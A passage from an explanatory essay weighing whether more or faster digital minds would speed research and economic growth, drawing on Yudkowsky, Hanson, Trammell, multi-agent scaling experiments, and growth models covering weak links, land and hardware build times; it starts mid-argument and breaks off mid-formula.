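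A very fast mind can get some of this benefit by learning more subjects. If a speciality takes five subjective years to master, a mind at speed 1,000 could master twenty of them in about five weeks, but it would not acquire twenty different ways of thinking. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* notes that basic research occasionally has only one right approach, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. A varied group is more likely to include someone who tries it, while a fast researcher with the wrong hunch may try many variations of the same wrong approach.

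Yudkowsky also doubts that research must scale poorly as researchers are added. If research is inherently serial, digital minds will face the same limit as human scientists. But he thinks the cause is more likely to be human institutions, including committees that fund the wrong projects and organisations in which only a few people can matter. In that case λ could be higher for digital minds than for humans, and adding minds would be closer in value to speeding them up. By 2013 he no longer expected faster chips to contribute much to an intelligence explosion, and thought that an AI would instead improve its algorithms and spread onto more of the existing hardware.

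### Hanson on a million fast copies

Hanson thinks that returns to research diminish too strongly for progress to rise in proportion to the number or speed of researchers. In a blog post about his book on ems, he responds to an imagined opponent who expects ems to finish inventing AI almost at once. The opponent replaces a thousand average AI researchers with a million ems, each a hundred times as good and a million times as fast. Multiplying the gains in number, quality and speed makes progress a hundred billion times as fast, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

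Hanson replies that a million ems at that speed would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also thinks that publication records exaggerate how much better the best researchers are, since a copy of a star researcher might do much worse in another field. And he says that, where people have measured it, progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it.

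His conclusion would fail even if progress rose only with the square root of the whole hundred-billion-fold increase. Progress would still be about 316,000 times as fast, and the three centuries would shrink to about eight hours. If the square root applied only to the number of researchers, the three centuries would shrink to three seconds.

Hanson's stronger argument is that most innovation comes from outside formal research. Firms and workers discover much of it while making and selling things, and advances in one area depend on advances in others. Faster researchers cannot speed up this part unless the rest of the economy speeds up too, so doubling their speed would not double useful innovation. The σ of 1 used earlier would then be too high for an economy in which only the researchers are faster. Hanson was writing about AI and expected it to take centuries at past rates of progress.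 That expectation now looks wrong, but this argument does not depend on it.

He adds that if innovation rose in proportion to the number of formal researchers, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, but the data show no strong relation between the two. This comparison probably understates the value of research, because other countries can use a discovery without having paid for it, so part of the benefit appears in their growth.

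## Is there a limit to how many minds can usefully work at once?

Jones's equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, even when λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5, a century of progress would take ten minutes with 28 trillion times as many researchers.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that it is implausible that adding more minds could speed up progress without limit. He gives the example of a factory that wants to make robots more quickly or cheaply. Its engineers have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, before the factory becomes much more productive. With today's tools, no number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, because the engineers could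 then test many changes at once.

He calls the tools and organisation that let more researchers work at the same time parallelization technology. In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. If P is the number of researchers that today's tools can keep usefully busy, then

effective research = min(N, P).

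Each extra researcher helps until the number of researchers, N, reaches P, the most who can usefully work at once. Beyond P, extra researchers add nothing, so λ, the elasticity of research output with respect to N, is zero. Better tools raise P, but finding them is itself research, which also has a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

The sudden stop at P is a simplification, since a real field would become crowded gradually. Trammell thinks that in the past P usually rose fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the bigger problem. If so, we can learn little about the limit from historical data, because human research workforces seldom reached it. A population of digital minds could grow much faster than any human workforce.

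### More chips and faster chips

Even with a vast number of chips, a company couldn't run every possible AI experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters, even if each could only be 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that, with today's technology, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they need earlier results to choose well.

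*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates groups of AI agents on tasks in which a step can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps of one day each, and its longest chain of dependent steps is 50 steps long. One agent needs 1,000 days. Twenty agents need at least 50 days, and so do a million, so the project can keep no more than 20 agents busy on average. If the agents and their experiments ran twice as fast, the minimum would fall to 25 days.

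A single experiment can also contain long chains. Training a neural network means adjusting it thousands of times, each time starting from the result of the last adjustment. More chips can share the calculations within one adjustment, but they can't make the next one start before the last has finished. Amdahl's law, one of the results behind *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), gives the most that a larger number of chips can achieve:

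speed-up = 1 / (f + (1−f)/C),

where C is the number of chips and f is the fraction of the work that must be serial. If f is 10 percent, ten chips make the run 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. No number of chips makes it more than ten times as fast. Chips that run twice as fast, with memory and connections to match, shorten the serial part too, so they halve the time of the run whatever C is. They would also halve the time of the physical simulations that Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, count among the problems that parallel computing cannot efficiently shorten.

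More chips still allow more or larger experiments in the same time. But somebody has to plan those experiments and learn from them, and Trammell's other source of the limit is the difficulty of coordinating many researchers. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

If experiments speed up along with thinking, effective research is s × min(N, P), and the difference between the effects of number and speed is largest. Once N exceeds P, doubling N has no effect, while doubling s still doubles the rate of progress.

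### Three possible outcomes

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI at an ever-increasing pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the usual argument for one. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Whether this loop accelerates depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the work gets harder. In Trammell's model, it also depends on how fast P rises.

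Suppose that each doubling of technology makes the next one twice as hard but lets the company run four times as many AI researchers. If all of them can work usefully, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table assumes that N and P start equal and that, below the limit, λ is 1.

| | No delay | Slower explosion | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of technology multiplies P by | 4 or more | 2.8 | 2 |
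| Time for the first doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 8.5 months | 12 months |
| Fifth | 23 days | 3 months | 12 months |
| Tenth | 17 hours | 16 days | 12 months |
| Technology becomes infinite after | 24 months | 41 months | Never |

By the start of the tenth doubling, the company can run 262,000 times as many AI researchers as it did at first. In the last column, it has useful work for only 512 times as many, just enough to keep up with the growing difficulty. Automation may still have raised the growth rate. If human researchers needed two years per doubling, AI has cut that to one year, but each later doubling also takes a year. If P rises by less than a factor of 2 per doubling, a possibility outside Trammell's three cases, growth slows even with research fully automated.

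Trammell leaves open how likely an explosion is. If algorithms have improved more slowly than the research effort behind them has grown, the loop does not explode in his model or in the usual one. If they have improved faster, the outcome depends on P, which he says economists have barely studied.

His argument applies only to research, where making the same discovery twice adds nothing. A second identical factory doubles output, so an economy could still grow very fast by using robots to build more robots.

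### Are copies easier to coordinate?

Trammell agrees that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs. He expects this to raise P a great deal, but only once, so a fast-growing population of researchers could later reach the limit again.

The size of that one-off rise could matter more than he suggests. If P in the steady-growth column started at 1,024 times N instead of equal to it, growth would accelerate for ten doublings before N caught up with P. By then technology would be doubling every nine hours. It would continue at that rate, which is formally steady growth, but few people would notice the difference from an explosion.

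P could also keep rising because companies invest in it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams of AI agents rely on elaborate written instructions, and predicts that developers will instead train agents to cooperate. Trammell said on Epoch AI's podcast that the limit comes from slow communication between human brains. A company could avoid some of that slow communication by running one mind four times as large instead of four separate employees. Estimates of λ from human teams would then be too pessimistic.

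Trammell also expects developers to eventually overcome the copies' shared blind spots by making AI teams more varied than human ones. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared teams of 2 to 16 agents, with the same total number of model calls for each team. Adding identical agents helped less and less, and smaller teams whose agents had different models or instructions did as well as teams of 16 identical agents.

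### Experiments with up to 100 agents

With AI agents, it is easy to run the same project with a hundred identical workers and then again with ten, which is impossible with human scientists. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 100 copies of a fairly small model 12 long tasks, from speeding up chip software to writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Each agent had 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. The agents worked alone, in teams of ten that shared an online forum, or, on four of the tasks, in a single large team.

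When agents worked alone and only the best result counted, the first 50 achieved 81 to 100 percent of the improvement that 100 achieved. A single team got better as it grew, but a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on each of those tasks. Across all 12 tasks, the ten teams' best result was on average 27 percent higher than the best of 100 agents working alone.

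Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in a large team copy one another and settle on one solution too soon. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. The forum may also have caused part of the decline, because its index showed only the newest and unread posts in teams of 64 and 100. Each large team size also had only one to five runs. Whatever the cause, 100 agents were too many for one team with these tools, but dividing them into ten groups made them useful again.

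On three tasks, teams in which a manager agent assigned all the work scored below agents working alone, because workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from each other only through it. But in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams with a central manager did 81 percent better than single agents on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into separate parts.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested one to eight agents on 30 machine-learning competitions. Each agent had its own graphics processor (GPU) and could build on solutions the others had found. Scores are the percentage of human competitors that the agents beat.

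| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Going from one agent to four helped a lot, but going from four to eight made no clear difference after the first few hours (standard errors are about 3.5 points). This may be a limit of the kind Trammell describes, or the remaining human competitors may be much harder to beat. Without sharing, eight agents had gained almost nothing over one by the end of the third day.

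Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula in which adding an agent always helps, but each one helps less than the one before. They built that property into the formula, so its good fit for one to eight agents is not evidence that adding more would always help.

### One agent for longer, or several at once?

In the same table, eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9, while one agent working for 24 hours, which uses the same GPU time, scored 56.8. That difference is within the margin of error, but at 144 GPU-hours the eight agents were 7.5 points ahead. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, classifying points in a network, a single agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. A team of two scored 5.4 points more than a single agent when both worked for six hours.

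If one agent and its GPU ran eight times as fast, the agent would do 24 hours' work in three hours and score about 56.8, no better than eight agents at normal speed. Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect the opposite.

The likely reason is that today's agents get stuck. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel raised the average best score on a programming contest problem by 21 percent over a single agent. But that score improved by only 1.2 percent over the second half of the run. On another task, a team whose agents periodically cleared their memories finished 15 percent ahead of agents that kept theirs. Running an agent faster only makes it get stuck sooner. If developers make agents that keep learning over long projects, speed will help more than these experiments suggest.

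A single agent does better than a team when each step of a task depends on the last. On sequential reasoning tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent below one agent with the same total number of steps. With the total fixed, each member of a larger team gets fewer steps, which is a serious handicap when the task is one long chain.

*PACE* (2026) describes a similar result from Tran and Kiela, who gave agents questions that require several facts in sequence and held the amount of thinking constant. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, one agent was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a group that debated the answer. The group was more accurate at 100 tokens, but that was too few for the single agent or the group to finish reasoning. Debate looks better when compared with many separate attempts. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves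 Compute Efficiency* (2026), it beat a vote among independent answers by 1.3 points with a similar amount of computing.

### Better tools raise the limit

How agents share information can matter more than how many there are. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), increasing a team from one agent to 16 raised its score on a web research test from 38.1 to 65.3 percent. With about the same amount of computing, eight agents using the paper's system scored 60.0 percent, while 16 using an older one scored 26.0 percent. The older system shows every agent's output to all the others, so each added agent gives the rest more to read.

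*WybeCoder* (2026) also reports how long it is useful to continue one attempt at a problem before starting a second, independent one. Its agents write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. For a single agent working step by step, a second attempt became the better choice after about 22 calls to the model. For a system that divided each proof among several agents, that point came after about 1,200 calls.

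In laboratory work, P also depends on equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot to test ideas on, and adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a working training method. A company that added agents without adding robots would soon have agents waiting for a robot.

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated λ from data on groups of agents. He found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could finish in half the time, which implies a λ of 0.5. Ord, who had hoped for a lower number, estimated that using ten times as many agents is equivalent to having one agent do three to five times as much work, or a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

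In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Ramez Naam is more doubtful. He thinks extra agents mainly finish work sooner, and that their help with harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. Yet the article's introduction says OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly with 10,000 agents. So a very large group can make a major discovery, though one success doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

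### The test that Trammell proposes

These experiments show that, with a given set of tools, adding more agents can stop helping, sometimes at fewer than a hundred, and that better tools can raise that limit. They don't show how fast P rises as AI improves, and that rate determines which of Trammell's three cases applies. Most also use tasks that a program can score within hours, whereas choosing a research problem or judging an unexpected result may be harder to divide among agents.

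Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period. The problem could be, for example, how to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Fixing the period helps separate the effect of crowding from the effect of improvements getting harder to find over time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can usefully work at once. The test could also be repeated with each new generation of AI, to show whether that number keeps pace with the number of agents that the same chips can run.

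Two studies used similar tasks and got conflicting results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four parallel agents did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents that organised themselves into three teams made seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent made none in 100. However, the teams' final model was only about half a percent better, and one of the seven accepted improvements was actually a new measurement of the starting point. Neither study used enough agents to find a limit.

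Trammell's paper also proposes checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT work without the earlier ones. If they do, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If not, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger group could not have gone much faster.

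## What would fast-growing numbers of digital minds do to economic growth?

Trammell's limit on parallel work applies to research, not to ordinary production. What matters most for production is how fast the workforce can grow.

In Solow's model, long-run growth depends on how fast the workforce grows, not on how large it is. In the earlier example, the workforce grew by 1 percent a year and output doubled every 28 years. If the workforce grew by 40 percent a year, output would double about every 20 months.

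Erdil and Besiroglu note that biology limits how fast human populations can grow, and that in models like Jones's this limit keeps long-run economic growth to something like 3 percent a year. But an economy could build more digital minds, just as it can build more machines. Labour would then be a reproducible input, meaning one that an economy can increase by investing part of its output.

### Hanson's growth model

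Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a growth model in which machines can replace workers. A later version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, uses the production function

Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c,

where M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, including people's training, and a, b and c measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour comes from two sources:

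L = H + U,

where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do the same jobs. An ordinary computer makes workers more productive, while a machine in U takes a worker's place.

Hanson sets a at 0.25, b at 0.5 and c at 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs raises output by only 71 percent. He chose diminishing returns to keep growth steady and his estimates conservative.

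People can consume output, turn it into other capital, or buy computers with it:

Y = C + K′ + p × (M′ + U′).

C is consumption, a prime marks the yearly addition to a stock, and p is the price of a computer, whether it is used as an ordinary computer or as a worker. The price falls at a steady rate d, population and general technology grow at steady rates, and nothing in the economy affects these rates.

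### When machine workers become worth buying

A computer has to earn its owner the normal return on an investment, r, and also make up for the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. Its yearly earnings therefore have to reach

(r + d) × p.

Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so d is about 35 percent a year. If r is 5 percent, a machine that costs $1 million has to earn about $400,000 a year. Nobody would buy it to replace a worker who earns $40,000, so U is zero, and wages rise with output per person as they have in the past. Six to seven years later, the same machine costs $100,000 and has to earn only about $40,000 a year. Investors then buy machine workers until wages equal (r + d) × p.

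In a more detailed version of the model, humans have a larger advantage over machines in some jobs than in others, so machines take over one job after another, though the change can still be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by the size of the human advantage, and the advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years, if output per person grew by 22 percent a year over that time.

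### Growth before and after

Before anyone buys machine workers, output grows at the rate

g = (g_A + a × g_H + c × d) / (1 − b − c),

where g_A is the growth rate of general technology and g_H that of the human population. Afterwards the rate is

g = (g_A + (a + c) × d) / (1 − a − b − c).

Hanson sets g_A at 1 percent and g_H at 1.5 percent. With these values, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before the switch, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 percent a year after it, doubling every 18 months.

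This tenfold rise has two causes. First, the exponent on labour, a, now multiplies a price decline of 35 percent instead of population growth of 1.5 percent, which makes the numerator five times as large. Second, the economy can now turn output into labour, so a also reduces the denominator, from 0.48 to 0.23.

The size of the workforce does not affect this growth rate. If the number of machine workers suddenly doubled, their wages would fall below what it costs to own them, and investors would buy fewer until the rest of the economy had grown to match.

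| Hanson's economy | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months |
| A fifth of labour's share stays with humans | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job, and a, b and c are 20 percent higher | Under 6 months |
| Machines can do every job, but computer prices never fall | 16 years |

The last row follows from the formula, though Hanson does not discuss it. With constant computer prices, reproducible labour would shorten the economy's doubling time only from 24 years before the switch to 16 after it. Most of Hanson's acceleration comes from being able to buy labour at computer prices while those prices are falling fast.

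Growth is much faster still if general technology improves and computers get cheaper as producers gain experience (learning by doing). Hanson sets the strength of this learning to give the same 16-year doubling time as before. If machines then take over just under 4 percent of labour's share, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. With technology improving at fixed rates, the same change would shorten it only to 14 years. At 4 percent, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without end. Because such a small change in machines' share has such a large effect, the result is better evidence that the model is sensitive than that growth will explode.

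Hanson defended the 18-month figure by pointing to his earlier study of historical doubling times, in which he estimated that growth would next jump around 2025, to a doubling time of one to two years. That date has passed, and the jump has not happened.

### Falling income per mind

After the switch, wages fall as fast as computer prices. A wage of $40,000 would be $20,000 after two years and $1,250 after ten. Interest rates would probably rise once growth took off, which could delay this fall by about two years but would not stop it.

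In the meantime, output doubles every 18 months, but the amount of machine labour doubles about every ten months, so each mind consumes less and less. Hanson compares this with Malthus's account of human populations. In his version, investors add minds until each one earns only the cost of its hardware. A machine may need less than a human does, so wages could fall below what a human needs to survive.

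Humans could still grow richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, because income from capital rises with output. Their wages could also keep rising if customers insisted that humans provide certain services, as in the 27-month case.

Trammell and Korinek are less sure that wages would fall. They compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the total paid to existing workers rises. Wages fall if robots improve so quickly that investors buy them instead of equipping human workers, or if land is scarce. Hanson's strongly diminishing returns have much the same effect as scarce land.

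### What if the minds are also faster?

Yudkowsky correctly complained that Hanson's paper never mentions faster minds. Computers in the paper get "better" only by doing the same tasks more cheaply.

One can add speed to the model by writing machine labour as headcount times speed, U = N × s. If a computer's price is proportional to its speed, a given sum buys the same amount of U whether it is spent on more minds or faster ones, so the growth formula doesn't change and output still doubles every 18 months. After ten years, the economy could have 2,900 times as many minds, or the same number running 2,900 times as fast.

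What does change is the income of each mind.

| | Growth in number only | Growth in speed only |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Doubles every 18 months | Doubles every 18 months |
| Income per mind, per calendar year | Halves every 2 years | Doubles every 18 months |
| Income per mind, per subjective year | Halves every 2 years | Halves every 2 years |

So the falling incomes that Hanson predicts are falling payments for each hour of thought. A mind that keeps getting faster could earn more every calendar year and still earn less for each hour it experiences. This assumes that ten times the speed is worth exactly ten times as much to an employer, and Erdil and Besiroglu list the value of a human with a brain ten times as fast as an open question.

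Speed matters more through its effect on the rates that Hanson fixes in advance. After the switch, growth depends only on how fast general technology improves and how fast computers get cheaper. If both rates doubled, output would double every nine months instead of every 18. Running researchers and laboratories at double speed could double both rates, at least for a while. With a λ of 0.5, twice as many researchers would raise both rates by only 41 percent, so output would double every 13 months.

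Hanson acknowledges that holding the pace of technology fixed probably makes his estimates too low. Yudkowsky's criticism of how the paper treats technology is therefore a good one, but it does not affect what the paper says about labour.

### Growth from reinvestment alone

Hanson's result depends on falling computer prices because he assumed strongly diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that doubling the workers and the capital doubles output. Growth can then be rapid even if technology and hardware prices never improve, because the economy invests output in more digital workers, who produce more output. Using American figures for output, capital and employment, they get

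g ≈ 1,262 × i × h^(−0.7),

where i is the share of output that the economy invests and h is the cost in dollars of the hardware for a digital worker as productive as an average human one. The number of workers is not in the formula.

They estimate h at $15,000, from the price of AI chips and a guess at how much computing a human brain does. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output would grow by about 30 percent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is at the high end of current estimates, h is $150,000 and growth would be 6 percent. At the $15,000 estimate, if 30 percent of the hardware wore out each year, the economy would have to invest about 40 percent of its output, as some East Asian countries have done, to keep growing by 30 percent.

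Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if only human consumption counts, digital workers have to give each person more or better goods, which may be harder than providing for more people. But they point out that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest would multiply output without any new inventions.

Trammell and Korinek describe the extreme case in which machines can do everything that workers do. The growth rate then depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year, and growth accelerates if that number keeps rising. They also show that the switch from workers to machines does not require computers to get cheaper. As long as machines that can do all work can be built, however expensive they are, rising human wages will eventually make them worth buying.

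Growth can also accelerate if research improves technology as in Jones's model. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the condition

λ/(1−φ) + R > 1,

where R measures returns to the inputs that the economy can reproduce. If R is 0.9, doubling all of those inputs raises output by a factor of 2^0.9. With λ/(1−φ) at about 0.32, as Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy imply, R has to be above 0.68. Today capital is reproducible and labour is not, so R is about one third and growth is steady. If labour were reproducible as well, R would be close to 1. Even Hanson's exponents, which add up to 0.77, would be enough. His economy grows steadily only because he does not let its growth feed back into technology.

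### How many digital workers could today's hardware run?

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. That equals the output of 80 million workers if people think at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, or about 240,000 tokens. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 million to 24 million people working eight hours a day.

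Dividing OpenAI's computing power by Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers, so nobody knows the number of workers to within even a factor of ten. The count also covers only tasks that AI can already do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

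Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that it ignored how fast the systems run, so its 7 million workers at human speed could equally be 700,000 at ten times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates the number of copies and their speed separately. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed.

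Seven million digital workers would hardly affect world output even if they could do every job, because the human workforce is about 500 times as large. Their growth rate matters more. If their number grew 4.6-fold a year, matching the growth in capacity to run AI agents, they would equal the human workforce in about four years. At 2.6-fold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for computing capacity, this would take six and a half years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with leading models, or billions with efficient open ones.

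So far, other industries have paid for this growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that spending on AI data centres and equipment has doubled during the boom, from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of American output. If that share doubled six more times, this spending would take up nearly the whole economy. After that, the number of digital workers could grow faster than output only if hardware became cheaper or more efficient.

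The cost of AI has fallen much faster than Hanson assumed. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance on five tests has dropped 13-fold a year since 2023, whereas Hanson assumed a 1.4-fold yearly drop for computers. With the 13-fold rate, his formula gives a doubling time of less than three months after the switch. But it also gives growth of nearly 14 percent a year before the switch, and no leading economy is growing anywhere near that fast. The cost of labour has clearly not fallen as much as the price of answering test questions.

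### Tasks that improve slowly

Economists' main objection is that machines may do most tasks extremely well and still leave some that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links because they limit the whole economy, as the weakest link limits a chain. For example, an office that can write reports instantly still has to wait for somebody to repair the wiring.

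How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In Hanson's model ε is 1, so output can rise without limit even if the amount of human work stays the same. Jones and Tonetti set ε at 0.3. Even an infinite amount of some tasks then raises output only by a factor of

(1/(1−v))^(ε/(1−ε)),

where v is the share of total cost that those tasks make up today. The formula assumes that everyone else goes on working where they were. Erdil and Besiroglu have a similar formula in which all the people and machines that automation frees move to the remaining tasks. The table applies both with ε at 0.3.

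| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if everything freed moves to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| All mental work (a third of costs) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The last column is an upper limit, since not every programmer can become an electrician. It also shows that output can make a huge one-off rise even with severe weak links, which would mean very fast growth if the rise came within a decade or two.

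Jones and Tonetti expect it to take far longer. They also simulated an economy in which capital and workers do move and automation speeds up research. If machines keep gaining on people as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060, provided machines can eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need humans, growth in income per person eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

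Hanson found the opposite when he left some jobs to humans. He gave humans a fifth of labour's share, and output still doubled every 27 months. The results differ because Hanson set ε at 1, which protects his economy from weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the American economy, which suggest that weak links are real but less severe than at 0.3.

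The pace of automation is just as disputed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by then. In that scenario, machines get about 10 percent better at each task every year, which looks slow next to recent progress in AI. But faster progress at tasks machines already do would not raise growth much if they still could not do the rest.

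*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while humans still have to decide which matrix to invert. Digital minds that could do all of a person's mental work could make that decision too. Weak links would then remain where work needs a body and robots are not good enough, or where customers want a human. Having more digital minds, or faster ones, would help little in those jobs.

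### Land and energy

Digital minds need electricity, and their factories need land. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that humanity could use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now before running out of sunlight, and build on nearly a hundred times as much land. If output needed land and energy in fixed proportion, land would run out first, after output had grown roughly a hundredfold. At one doubling every 18 months, that would take ten years. If output doubled every month, as Hanson later guessed for an economy of ems, it would take under seven months. More efficient use of land and energy would postpone these dates.

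Scarce land can also slow growth long before it runs out. In a model by Trammell and Korinek in which machines do all the work and land is fixed, the growth rate is

g = g_A / (land's share of output).

If technology improves by 1 percent a year and land's share is 5 percent, output grows by 20 percent a year and doubles every three and a half years. That is still more than ten times as fast as the same economy with human labour. But if land were as hard to replace as Jones and Tonetti's weak links, its share would rise towards 100 percent and growth would eventually slow.

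### The time it takes to build a mind's hardware

Hanson assumes that investors get machine workers the instant they pay for them. In his model, a delay would make machines more expensive and output lower at every date, but output would still double every 18 months because computer prices would keep falling at the same rate.

Building time matters more when growth comes from reinvestment. Suppose an economy invests enough to grow at a rate g₀ if new hardware starts work at once. If the hardware takes T years to build, whatever arrives today comes from the investment of T years ago, when the economy was smaller. The growth rate g is then the solution of

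g = g₀ × e^(−gT).

| Doubling time with no delay | 6 months to build | 1 year to build | 2 years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 months | 32 months | 35 months | 41 months |
| 12 months | 16 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| 1 month | 3.4 months | 5.1 months | 8 months |

The first row shows Erdil and Besiroglu's economy, which grows by 30 percent a year without delays. Waiting a year for hardware slows it only a little. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion with a model in which some of each investment pays off early and some late. They expect typical delays of a few years, which might reduce growth to about 60 percent of its rate without delays. They also note that China's economy has grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods and by about 15 percent in its best years, so 30 percent would be only double that best rate.

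An economy that would otherwise double every month is much more sensitive to how long hardware takes to build. If hardware takes a year, the economy would have to order equipment for an economy 4,096 times its present size to keep up that pace. It doesn't have the resources to do that, so its doubling time lengthens to about five months.

Faster minds could shorten the wait. If nine months of that year were spent on design and planning, minds running 100 times as fast would finish that work in under three days, leaving three months of construction. The economy would then double about every two and a half months. Extra planners at human speed could save as much time only if the design and planning could be split among many people working at once.

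## With a given amount of computing power, is it better to run more minds or faster ones?

A chip used to speed up one digital planner can't also run another, so a company with a fixed amount of computing power has to trade off the number of planners it runs against their speed.

Yudkowsky thought that being able to choose between more minds and faster ones could only help the owner of better chips. In a 2008 exchange about labour, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he imagined that the processors running a group of researchers became a hundred times as fast. Their owner could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or choose any mix of the two. Since the owner will choose whatever gives the fastest progress, the gain must be at least as large as from a hundredfold speed-up.

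The argument is sound if each chip becomes a hundred times as fast, provided that laboratories and everything else the researchers depend on speed up too. The same number of chips then finishes each step of thought in a hundredth of the time. If the owner instead gets a hundred times as many chips of the old kind, the owner can make one mind faster only by dividing each step of its thinking among many chips, which lose time passing results to one another.

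### The break-even price of speed

Let C be the budget, measured as the number of minds it could run at human speed, and suppose that a mind at speed s uses s^γ units of computing. If γ is 1, a mind at double speed costs twice as much to run. If γ is 2, it costs four times as much. The budget then pays for

N = C / s^γ

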